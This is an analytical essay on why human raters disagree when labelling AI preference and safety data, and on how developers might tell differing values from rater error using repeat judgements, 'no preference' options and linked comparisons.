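If carelessness caused most disagreement, raters would often disagree with themselves too. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rate some of the pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order. Their ratings moved by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points. Yet different people agreed only modestly, scoring 0.61 for similarity in form and 0.33 for similarity in meaning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These raters had stable opinions that differed, though they were judging similarity rather than which response they preferred.

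Preferences seem to be less stable when they are weak. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They often failed to choose a response again if they had first called it "slightly better", but were more consistent when they had called it "much better". The researchers left the "slightly better" judgements out of their later tests.

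In the figures from Zhang and colleagues, raters strongly preferred opposite responses on only 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In the other split pairs, 28% of MultiPref and 9% of HelpSteer2, at least one side had only slight preferences, and chance may account for many of these splits. Chance is less likely to explain strong preferences on both sides, although the evidence for this difference comes from only ten people.

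Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, make the strongest case that ratings can be unstable. In PRISM, whose participants rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, they found 44 cases where the same person rated identical responses from the same model at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One person rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100.

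Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to non-attitudes, meaning that the rater had no preference and gave a number because the task required one. In another 14, they thought the rater had formed a preference on the spot. For example, one rater gave 87 and later 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it first as balanced and then as evasive. They attributed four to inattention or confusion about the task, and considered only one a real preference that had not yet settled.

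These proportions describe only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how common inconsistency is. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a reason to have a preference, so it is unsurprising that greetings produced non-attitudes.

The paper's estimates of how often raters are inconsistent are hard to interpret. In its main estimate, people gave conflicting ratings in 136 of 683 pairs of similar items (20%), while a check on about 44,000 pairs put the rate at 55%. But the response was the same both times in only 65 of the 136 cases. In the rest, people were rating different responses and may have liked one more.

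Even a careful expert can be inconsistent. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes a reader who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, then did so again months later. The divisions were much the same the second time, but the labels differed. The changes followed a pattern, with similar sequences of labels starting one step apart. This is only one person, but it shows that a change of mind needn't be random.

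Consistency over a few days doesn't rule out error either. Raters under the prolonged strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe could show the same bias when they repeat their judgements three days later, and so seem consistent.

### Taste, ambiguity and the missing category

Zhang and colleagues read samples of split pairs and developed ten categories of causes for the disagreement. A pair could fall into several categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

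| Possible cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Request open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model lacks an ability | 4% | 4% |
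| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in the responses | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The two responses were 356 and 53 words long. A rater who wants a quick answer and a rater who wants a list of things to consider will choose differently, and neither is mistaken.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not rater error. The table can't fully support this because it has no category for careless raters. Its last row covers mistakes by the language model, which some raters may have missed or thought unimportant. If a rater had clicked at random on the necklace pair, the researchers would still have seen a long response beside a short one and attributed the disagreement to length. To show that length causes disagreement, we would also need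 to know how often responses differ as much in length when raters agree.

The percentages are also rough. The researchers developed the categories on 100 split pairs from each dataset, and three of them then labelled 50 more from each. They agreed moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. With samples of this size, a percentage could easily be off by ten points.

Carelessness alone is a poor explanation for disagreements about style, because there is often no correct answer for a careful rater to find. Instructing all raters to favour short answers could produce agreement, but those who like long ones would then be applying the developer's taste instead of their own.

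Raters can also disagree because a request is ambiguous. One user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the software, while the other began to imitate it. Raters who disagree about which response is better may want the same thing from a chatbot and differ only about what this user meant.

Rating instructions can be ambiguous too. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" might mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater would give the same ratings if asked again, so consistent disagreement doesn't prove that raters hold different values. The instructions caused the disagreement if the raters would agree once the developer explained which kind of help to reward.

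### Questions closer to fact

Raters often disagree even when they aren't asked what they like. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) collected new labels for 225 items from a dataset where people judge whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. A majority of the new raters confirmed the original label for 83% of contradictions, 71% of neutral items and 69% of items where the image supported the sentence. Overall, about a quarter of the labels changed.

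The original dataset had one label per item, so some changes probably correct one person's mistake. Others may reflect ambiguity. If a photograph shows a woman holding a suitcase at a station, one careful rater might say it supports the sentence "A woman is travelling", while another might point out that she could be meeting somebody.

*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reports a similar pattern for a task that uses two sentences and no image. Raters could choose more than one label if they were unsure, but in 83% of cases they chose only one. Much of the variation therefore came from raters who each gave a clear answer but disagreed with one another. New raters also gave different labels to items on which the original raters had all agreed.

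This weakens the idea that disagreement means confusion, but it is only weak evidence that raters hold different values. Raters who disagree about the woman at the station probably differ on how much a reader may infer. A project could choose a rule, such as "assume what is most likely", without choosing between things that people want.

When raters disagree about a chatbot answer that contains a checkable fact, error is the most natural explanation. One PRISM participant rated the same accurate answer about burying a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure hunt) 89 the first time and 15 the second. A 74-point difference is hard to explain by a wish for more detail the second time. Even when the question is factual, disagreement about the length or tone of two equally accurate answers is a matter of taste.

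### Harmful and offensive content

The evidence on harm is more mixed. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tested whether human labels in two safety datasets follow principles that people might want a chatbot to respect. They took the 21 starting principles from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project that let the public help choose a chatbot's principles, and asked GPT-4o which response in each pair better followed each principle. They then examined the pairs in which at least one principle favoured one response and none favoured the other.

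Human labels contradicted the principles on 28.9% of these pairs in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and on 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. A guess is wrong half the time, so if guessing were the only cause, about 58% of the HH-RLHF labels and 29% of the PKU-SafeRLHF labels would have to be guesses.

The 21 principles didn't conflict on these pairs, so conflicts among them can't explain these labels. That is evidence that the labels were errors, but some raters may have cared about something not on the list, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some pairs. Anthropic's raters largely followed their own intuitions, while PKU-SafeRLHF used specific categories of harm. These clearer categories may have reduced arbitrary choices, which could help explain the difference between the datasets, though they differ in other ways too.

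Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) argue in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that disagreement among raters can reflect their values rather than error. They studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts that crowdworkers labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal, with three raters per post. Raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 posts used for training. Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 42.6% were labelled only "hate speech" or "offensive". The researchers suggest that raters agreed these posts were bad but drew the line between offence and hatred in different places.

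HateXplain also records which words raters highlighted to justify their labels. In 58% of cases where two raters disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive, at least half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. This is good evidence against misreading, since both raters had noticed the same slur or threat. It doesn't show that a rater would give the post the same label a week later.

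The rate of disagreement doesn't distinguish values from noise either. Suppose every post has a correct label and each rater gets one post in five wrong, independently of the others. All three are right on $0.8^3$, or 51%, of posts, so they disagree on about 49%, which is almost exactly the rate in HateXplain. The concentration of disputes between hate and offence doesn't settle the question, because careless raters would also be more likely to confuse neighbouring categories. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three raters per post they can't separate real differences in standards from noise, since a two-to-one split could mean that one person misread the post.

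A third dataset, PluriHarms, lets us compare a person's ratings of similar prompts. Its 100 raters scored how harmful it would be for a chatbot to answer each prompt, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they judged to differ only in wording. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

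Such reversals are hard to defend as values, but they come from very few prompts, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Most people were fairly consistent even in this test, so inconsistency can't explain all the disagreement about harm.

### Political and cultural questions

Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many Americans gave almost random answers when asked the same policy questions at different times. He concluded that they had no real opinion on those issues. Raters may likewise have no real opinion on whether a chatbot's answer to an unfamiliar controversy is neutral enough.

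On long-debated issues, political opinions follow clearer patterns. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) cites a 2024 Merdeka Center survey of young Malaysians. Overall, 49% supported privileges for the Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and indigenous groups, while 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race and religion. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges and 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment, differences that random answers would not produce.

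Chua and colleagues also ran an experiment with 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts based on local online discussions. Three participants judged three responses to each prompt and could accept any number. For 79% of the prompts, most of the participants accepted at least two responses. A method that rewards only the most accepted response would ignore the others. For example, the response in the third position was the single winner on 14 prompts, but a majority accepted it on 73.

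Chua and colleagues suggest that a question can have several valid answers from different cultural or historical perspectives. Their example is Malaysia's independence, which some people date to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A rater who knows the history might accept both dates, and it would be a mistake to count either as an error.

However, the 79% isn't itself evidence of shared perspectives, because random judgments would produce about the same figure. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, a given response would have won a majority 72% of the time, and at least two of the three responses would have won one on about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because many explain why a response makes sense locally. These reasons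 show that people can tolerate several answers, which is a milder form of disagreement than wanting opposite things.

When raters split on a political question they have argued about for years, the split is therefore likely to reflect their values. But raters judging whether a chatbot handled a new controversy fairly may be forming an opinion as they answer.

### How much do people's backgrounds explain?

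If disagreement reflects values, we might expect it to follow differences in age, country, religion or politics. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Sap and colleagues showing that raters' identities and beliefs affect which language they label as toxic. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents data for studying such effects in chatbot safety, with many ratings of each conversation and each rater's age group, gender and racial or ethnic group. Having many ratings helps because, with only three per item, a difference between groups is easy to confuse with a difference between individual raters.

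Large differences between groups can still leave most of the variation unexplained. Suppose a project recruits equal numbers of people from the two Malaysian groups above. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat the groups as separate and count everyone who did not choose equal treatment as supporting the privileges. Support is then 73% in one group and 35% in the other. The share of the total variance that lies between the groups is

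$$\frac{(0.73-0.54)^2}{0.54 \times 0.46} \approx 0.15,$$

where 0.54 is the average level of support. The remaining 85% lies between people in the same group, and includes any careless answers. If support were 60% in one group and 40% in the other, group membership would explain only 4%.

A pool that includes every group in the right proportions can still misrepresent individuals. Knowing that a rater is Malay helps a developer guess that rater's view of the privileges, but the guess would be wrong for roughly a quarter of Malay respondents. Most preferences about chatbot answers, such as whether they should use bullet points, are probably less closely tied to group membership than this view is.

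Raters' backgrounds explain even less about who is inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms to measure how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. Race, gender, age, education, income, politics and religion predicted almost none of this variation. In their statistical model, about half of the remaining variance was due to the theme and only 11% to lasting differences between people.

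This counts against the idea that a few careless raters cause the inconsistency. Some topics seem to be harder to judge consistently, or to contain prompts that vary more in harmfulness. The measure can't distinguish these two explanations, because it compares ratings of different prompts. A rater who considers one privacy request harmless and another dangerous may be making a sensible distinction.

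### What happens to disputed items in training?

In theory, a reward model trained on every vote should learn a smaller gap between the rewards of two responses when raters are divided over them. Zhang and colleagues tested this on pairs of responses the model hadn't seen. They compared pairs on which raters had strong opposite preferences with pairs on which raters agreed, and measured how often the model gave the divided pair the smaller gap. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time.

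| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, trained on majority labels | 46% | 48% |
| Bradley–Terry, trained on all votes | 44% | 49% |
| Trained to predict the spread of opinion as well as the average | 62% | 58% |

The standard models did slightly worse than chance even when trained on all the votes. Two much larger public reward models did no better on MultiPref, scoring 49% and 40%. The mathematics holds if the model can fit the vote on every pair, but a real model has to predict from the text alone whether people will disagree about a new pair. Training on all the votes reduced the models' confidence even on pairs where raters agreed. On those pairs in MultiPref, the average predicted chance that a rater would choose the favoured response fell from 79% to 67%. Minority votes seem to have made the models less confident in general, without helping them identify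 the pairs on which raters disagreed.

Replacing raters with a language model doesn't help. In another test on MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues found that a language model judge picked a winner on 74% of the pairs that divided raters and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. When people had disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse, the judge chose the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

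Some developers remove disputed pairs before training. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, which reduced the dataset from about 12,000 pairs to 10,000. This keeps the reward model from learning a firm preference from a split vote, but leaves it without direct training data on the questions that divide people most.

Keeping the disputed items and taking the majority label also has a drawback. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a small language model to classify the HateXplain posts using majority labels. It matched the majority on 80% of posts where raters had agreed but on only 58% of disputed ones. The lower figure is partly expected, because on a two-to-one split an individual rater matches the majority only two times in three. More worryingly, when the model was wrong about posts on the line between hate and offence, its average confidence was still 71%.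 Training on the share of votes for each label reduced that to 65% but didn't improve accuracy.

Filtering raters can change the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. They split the raters into two halves by how much their ratings varied within themes, then repeatedly drew panels of five and took a majority vote. The more consistent half rated prompts an average of 13 points out of 100 more harmful, so this filter made the combined judgement stricter.

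The stricter judgement isn't necessarily more accurate. A rater who considers nearly everything in a theme dangerous will rate more consistently than one who distinguishes between prompts. The filter may therefore have removed some careful, more permissive raters along with some careless ones.

The detailed results also make the headline figure of 18.6% harder to interpret. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% could refer to the 17 prompts or to both sets together. Any half of the raters would probably change some verdicts on closely divided prompts, so the fairest comparison would be with randomly chosen halves. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

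## Can the data show which kind of disagreement they contain?

The data can't distinguish mistakes from differing values if each rater makes one judgement and the developer keeps no record of who made it. For example, two pools of raters might compare blunt and encouraging answers about business plans. In the careless pool, every rater wants the blunt answer but picks the other one by mistake 38% of the time. In the divided pool from the earlier sections, 70% want bluntness, 30% want encouragement, and everyone makes a mistake 20% of the time. The blunt answer gets 62% of the judgements in both pools.

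A million anonymous judgements would give a very precise estimate of the 62% figure but wouldn't show which pool they came from. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that any test based only on such data is wrong at least half the time for one of the two pools. Yet the developer should treat the pools differently, because the other 38% of judgements are all mistakes in one pool and mostly sincere preferences in the other.

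### Asking the same rater twice

Suppose the developer shows every rater the same pair again a few weeks later. Assume for now that errors are independent, so that a rater who slipped the first time is no more likely to slip the second time. In the careless pool, a rater's two answers match if both are blunt or both are encouraging:

$$0.62^2 + 0.38^2 \approx 0.53.$$

In the divided pool, a rater's answers match if the rater reports their real preference twice or makes a mistake twice. This probability is the same for both groups:

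$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68.$$

In both pools, two different raters agree 53% of the time. Careless raters agree with themselves no more often than that, while raters in the divided pool agree with themselves 15 percentage points more often.

Saravanan and colleagues turn this gap into a general measure. Score a choice of the blunt answer as $+1$ and the encouraging one as $-1$, and let $m(z)$ be the average score that a rater of type $z$ would give over many repetitions. They call the variance of $m(z)$ across raters the persistent disagreement, $\tau$. If $D_{\text{diff}}$ is the chance that two different raters disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ the chance that one rater's two answers disagree, then

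$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

This holds because two answers scored $\pm 1$ differ with probability $\tfrac12(1 - \text{their average product})$. The average product is $\mathbb{E}[m(z)^2]$ for one rater's two answers and $(\mathbb{E}[m(z)])^2$ for two different raters, and these differ by $\tau$, the variance of $m(z)$. In the careless pool, $\tau$ is zero. In the divided pool, $m(z)$ is 0.6 for the majority and −0.6 for the minority, so $\tau$ is 0.30 and the gap is half that, 0.15.

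If we also assume that there are two opposed groups and that both are equally careful, we can recover the error rate and the size of the minority. Let $a$ be the share of repeated answers that match and $s$ the share of judgements for the majority's answer. The probability $q$ that raters report their own preference and the minority's share $m$ are then

$$q = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}, \qquad m = \frac12\left(1 - \frac{2s-1}{2q-1}\right).$$

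With $a = 0.68$ and $s = 0.62$, these give $q = 0.8$ and $m = 0.3$, as they should.

Telling the pools apart takes few raters. With 400, the matching rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the 15-point difference between the pools is about six standard errors.

However, independent errors are a strong assumption. If 32% of the careless pool remembered their first answer and repeated it, the matching rate would rise from 53% to 68%, and the careless pool would look exactly like the divided one. A longer delay before repeating the question helps. Swapping the order of the two responses also helps, because a rater who always clicks on the left would otherwise seem perfectly consistent. The developer could also use a new pair with the same contrast, which nobody can remember. But a different answer to a new pair isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone may want bluntness about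 a restaurant and encouragement about a teenager's first business.

### Raters who don't mind either way

Raters can disagree persistently without wanting opposite things. Suppose that 24% of a third pool always choose the blunt answer, while the other 76% have no preference and pick at random because the form requires a choice. The blunt answer again gets $0.24 + 0.38 = 0.62$ of the judgements. Repeated answers match 62% of the time, and $\tau$ is 0.18, even though nobody in this pool wants encouragement. The same figures would result if everyone wanted bluntness but 76% clicked without reading.

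There is a simple check for this. If no rater leans towards encouragement, each chooses the blunt answer with some probability $p$ of at least one half. For any such rater,

$$p - \big(p^2 + (1-p)^2\big) = (2p-1)(1-p) \ge 0,$$

so the rater's answers match no more often than the rater chooses the blunt answer. Averaging over the pool, the matching rate can't exceed the blunt answer's share of the judgements, here 62%. The divided pool's 68% is above this limit, so some of its raters must lean towards encouragement. A rate below the limit doesn't settle the matter, because a divided pool can also be careless.

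A more direct remedy is to let raters answer "no preference." In the third pool, 76% would do so if they answered honestly. According to a theorem by Saravanan and colleagues, that is the most a 62–38 split allows, and the true share could be anywhere from zero to 76%. They show that repeated questions identify persistent disagreement and that a "no preference" option identifies the share of raters who have no preference, so a developer who wants both quantities needs both kinds of data.

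The researchers tested this on simulated raters whose disagreement called for one of three actions: removing noise, personalising the model, or asking for more information. They gave all three cases the same anonymous votes. A rule based on those votes did little better than chance, and only a rule that used both repeated questions and the "no preference" option identified all three cases reliably. The simulation followed the assumptions of their theorems, including independent errors, so it is more a check of the mathematics than a test of how the method works on people.

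Their formal guarantee also requires a lot of data. If both quantities lie at least 0.15 from the thresholds that separate the actions, the bound requires about 6,800 pairs of repeated answers for a developer to be 95% sure of choosing the right action for one question. This is far more than the 400 above because the bound covers the worst case, but it suggests that a developer will have to combine evidence from many similar questions.

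### Mistakes that don't go away

Raters can also be consistent because they keep misreading the instructions. Suppose everyone in a fourth pool wants blunt criticism, but 30% take "helpful" to mean "emotionally supportive" and so choose the encouraging answer. If everyone also accidentally picks the other answer 20% of the time, this pool gives the same results as the divided one.

| Pool | Blunt answer's share | Same rater's answers match | Would say "no preference" |
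|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wants bluntness, 38% slips | 62% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% want bluntness, 30% encouragement, 20% slips | 62% | 68% | 0% |
| 24% want bluntness, 76% don't mind | 62% | 62% | 76% |
| Everyone wants bluntness, 30% misread the task, 20% slips | 62% | 68% | 0% |

Asking the question more times wouldn't distinguish the second row from the fourth. The developer has to change something that would matter to a mistaken rater but not to one who wants encouragement, and the obvious choice here is the instructions. If the developer explains that "helpful" means useful for deciding whether to start the business, raters who misread the word should switch. Raters who want encouragement may switch too, because they are now applying the developer's standard, so the developer should also ask raters which answer they would want for themselves.

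When raters are mistaken about the subject rather than the task, the developer can give them the facts. In the food supplement example, 35 of the cautious answer's 55 percentage points came from raters who wrongly believed the supplement was dangerous. If the developer showed everyone convincing evidence that it was safe, the cautious answer's share would fall to 20%. The lost 35 points were mistakes by those raters' own standards, and the remaining 20 are a better estimate of how many people value caution for its own sake.

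People may change an answer merely because someone has given them a hint, so such a test needs a control group. These raters could read an equally long text about something irrelevant. The choice of facts also matters, since a developer who mentions the supplement's safety record but not its price is steering the vote. And a rater who doesn't switch may not believe the evidence.

Asking raters for their reasons can catch other mistakes. "I thought I was marking the worse answer" reveals an error, while "I'd give up if someone spoke to me like that" suggests a preference. But people can invent reasons for careless choices, so a fluent explanation is weaker evidence of a preference than a correct prediction of how the same person will judge the next pair.

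The developer should ask raters on both sides to explain their choices. If only those who chose encouragement had to do so, the check would correct the majority's mistakes but not the minority's. In the divided pool, encouragement gets 38% of the judgements, with 24 points from people who want it and 14 from people who want bluntness but chose encouragement by mistake. Correcting only those mistakes would leave encouragement with 24%, although 30% of raters want it. Checking everyone would give the correct 30%.

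### How much must each rater answer?

A developer who wants to serve the whole population needs to know how strongly people feel, as well as whether they disagree about a pair. One anonymous judgement per rater is even less informative about strength of feeling than about disagreement. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn from such data which response has the highest average reward, however many raters there are.

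Their 90–10 example shows why. The response that offends the minority gets 56% of the votes even though its average reward is 0.6 lower than the other response's. In a population where everyone gives that same response a reward 0.24 higher than the other, it also gets 56% of the votes, but it has the higher average reward. Because the votes are identical, no calculation on them can pick the response with the higher average reward in both populations.

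*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a seemingly opposite result under stronger assumptions. It shows that one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. In its model, every response is a list of numerical features, and a rater's utility is a weighted sum of those features. The weights form a vector $\theta$ of length 1 for every rater, so someone who cares little about offensiveness must care more about something else. The developer can also ask about any combination of features, and in the main version of the model raters never make mistakes.

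A comparison is then a direction $q$, the difference between the two responses' features, and the rater says yes if $q$ points to the same side as $\theta$. If we average one rater's answers over all directions, counting each yes as $q$ and each no as zero, then by symmetry the result points exactly along $\theta$. Its length $c_d$ depends only on the number of features $d$, so it is the same for every rater. With two features it is $1/\pi$. The developer can therefore ask each of many raters about a random direction, average their answers in the same way, and divide by $c_d$ to get the average $\theta$, which is enough to compute the average utility of any response.

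In the 90–10 example, the hurt minority feels more than 20 times as strongly as the majority. If the majority has no equally strong feelings about anything else, arrows of equal length can't represent the two groups. The theorems by Ge and colleagues and by Shirali and colleagues are therefore compatible, and the impossibility result is safer to rely on when some people have more at stake.

Even in this favourable model, one comparison per rater doesn't reveal how opinion is divided. Suppose that in one population half of the raters always choose the blunter answer and half the more encouraging one, while in another half always choose the longer answer and half the shorter. Give them two pairs:

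- a long blunt answer against a short encouraging one;
- a short blunt answer against a long encouraging one.

Both populations split 50–50 on both pairs. But if each rater judges both pairs, those divided over tone choose the blunt answer twice or not at all, while those divided over length choose it once. The developer can therefore tell what the disagreement is about by linking each rater's two judgements.

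Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to determine the entire distribution of raters. One comparison per rater determines the population average of every odd function of $\theta$, meaning one that changes sign when a rater's tastes are reversed. The product of two odd functions is even, and two answers from the same person determine the averages of these products. Odd and even functions together describe the whole distribution. Ge and colleagues also show that one graded question per rater is enough, such as whether the rater *strongly* prefers one response, if everyone means the same thing by "strongly". Estimating fine details of the distribution takes more raters when each gives only two answers than when each gives more.

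*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies a similar model in which raters choose according to Bradley–Terry probabilities. According to Halpern and colleagues' summary, one comparison per rater isn't enough to identify the types of rater, but two are enough under mild structural conditions.

In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) credit Qin and colleagues with showing that pairwise comparisons can't identify the types of rater and that rankings of three or more responses are "necessary for identification". Taken literally, this conflicts with the theorem by Ge and colleagues, who use only pairs. The two results are compatible if "only pairwise preferences" means one comparison per rater, or comparisons that aren't linked to a rater. A ranking of three responses contains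 three comparisons known to come from the same person, so it is a convenient way to get linked judgements, though not the only one.

A developer may not need a full ranking. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that, again under structural conditions, asking raters to choose the best of three responses identifies a model of their preferences almost completely. Suppose half of a pool ranks a blunt answer first, a balanced one second and an encouraging one third, and the other half ranks them in reverse. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50, as it would if everyone chose at random. But when asked for the best of the three, nobody in the divided pool picks the balanced answer, while raters choosing at random pick it a third of the time. The conditions matter because people who sincerely held all six possible rankings in equal numbers would also pick each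 answer a third of the time.

A developer can also get some evidence of how strongly raters feel without asking them more questions. Halpern and colleagues point to research on response times, which can indicate the strength of a preference when the choice alone does not. In the 90–10 example, we would expect the minority to reject the offensive response immediately and the majority to hesitate. But raters who click without reading are also quick, and long answers take longer to read regardless of preference, so response times are most useful when the developer can compare them with the same rater's times on other pairs.

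### Training on linked judgements

Shirali and colleagues propose two ways to get closer to the average reward once the developer knows more about the raters. The less demanding one needs only pairs of judgements by the same person, which may concern different prompts. A model trained on these pairs estimates how likely one person is to make any two given choices, and therefore what would happen if that person saw the same question twice. The variance in raters' choice probabilities, divided by the square of the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, approximates the variance of their rewards. For the divided pool this gives 1.4, while the true variance is 1.6. Training then corrects for that variance. In a small simulation with three equally common groups, standard training favoured a middle response that did not have the highest average reward, and the correction moved the model towards the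 responses that did.

Their other method requires a judgement from every group on every pair, and trains only on pairs where all groups agree. This follows from the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose one group prefers the first response by 2 points and an equally large group prefers the second by 1, so the first response leads by 0.5 on average. Both groups choose the first with probability $0.88 \times 0.27 = 0.237$ and both choose the second with probability $0.12 \times 0.73 = 0.087$. The ratio of these probabilities is $e^{1}$, because multiplying the groups' odds adds their leads. Halving the exponent gives the correct average of 0.5. Pooling the votes in the usual way would give a lead of only 0.30.

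The method discards the 68% of cases in which the two groups disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any method that trains the language model directly on the judgements must discard such cases if it is to find the right answer with unlimited data. The approach also depends on people being inconsistent. If each group always chose its favourite, the groups would never agree on a pair that divides them, and the method would learn nothing about that pair.

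To test it, the researchers relabelled HH-RLHF with three simulated groups who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A standard reward model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and the new method reached 93.9%. But the standard model had one label per pair, while the new method used judgements drawn repeatedly from all three groups until they agreed. Doing this with human raters would be expensive, and they might become suspicious if asked the same question over and over.

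Shirali and colleagues suggest that learning a separate reward for each group and averaging them may be more practical. Researchers have found ways to do something similar for individuals with fewer resources. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes reward models that use many raters' linked judgements to learn a few basic scores, which might correspond to bluntness, length or caution. Each rater's reward then requires only a short list of weights for how much each score matters to them. Freedman cites a finding that as few as ten comparisons can be enough to estimate a new person's weights. Storing these weights takes little space, and the developer can choose openly how to combine the individual rewards. However, Freedman's own demonstration used simulated raters.

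Linking judgements to raters helps only if the model allows for different values. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) tracks who made each comparison, but it assumes that every pair has one true preference, which each rater reverses with their own probability. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it would therefore classify the minority in the divided pool as bad raters. A model with individual weights can make the opposite error, because it will record a rater's consistent misreading of the instructions as a preference.

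### Keeping the spread without knowing its cause

Some methods try to preserve disagreement in anonymous data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which a reward model gives each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. The predicted chance that a rater prefers one response to another is the chance that a score drawn from the first distribution exceeds one drawn from the second. A response that beats a strong rival 62% of the time but nonsense only 65% must have a wide distribution, because its quality alone can't explain both results.

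The researchers attribute a wide range to "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the training data. This includes raters' values, their lapses of reasoning and the instructions they received. The careless and divided pools produce the same judgements, so they would get the same ranges. The width is also hard to estimate from a single pair. If the scores follow bell curves, a 62% win rate fits an average lead of 0.31 with a combined standard deviation of 1 just as well as an average lead of 1 with a combined standard deviation of 3.3.

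Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a mixture of judgements from HH-RLHF, in which some raters had been asked to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward models' training data didn't record which instruction applied. Judging responses by the low end of their score ranges made the models less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. The method needs no extra data from raters. However, the hidden context in this test was a difference in instructions, so the result doesn't show that the method can separate values from error.

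Another approach keeps several rewards. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits a small set of weighted rewards so that the share favouring each response matches the share of raters who prefer it. If 62% of raters choose the blunt answer, rewards with 62% of the total weight should favour it. The developer can use each reward to train a separate version of the language model, then show users several answers or pick the version that suits a user best. In the paper's experiments, the method brought the weighted shares closer to the raters' splits. It requires more training and storage than a single reward, because the developer needs several reward models and perhaps several language models.

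The method is easy to apply because it needs no record of who made each judgement, but it also can't distinguish a divided pool from a careless one. It would give encouragement 38% of the weight in both the divided pool, where only 30% of raters want it, and the careless pool, where nobody does. If the raters were choosing between two doses of a medicine, over a third of the weight could go to rewards that favour the wrong dose. The method may also fail to distinguish the population divided over tone from the one divided over length. Two rewards that differ only over tone would match both populations' 50–50 votes on both pairs, even though one population doesn't care about tone.

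### A new rater or a second judgement?

Asking a rater to judge the same pair again can do more to distinguish differences in values from error than any number of first judgements by new people. Using a repeat judgement instead of a new rater's also loses little precision in estimating the 62%. In the divided pool, one rater's two answers have a correlation of 0.32, so they count as 1.5 independent judgements under the formula for the effective number of raters, compared with two in the careless pool.

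Suppose a developer can collect 10,000 judgements of the business-plan pair. Asking 10,000 people once gives a standard error of about half a percentage point. Asking 9,600 people, then asking 400 of them again, increases that error by about 1% in the divided pool, and the 400 repeated answers are enough to distinguish this pool from the careless one. In practice, the developer would spread the repeats over many pairs of the same kind, with at least two raters on each, and compare how often raters disagree with themselves and with each other. This would measure the persistent disagreement for that kind of pair, but not for each individual pair.

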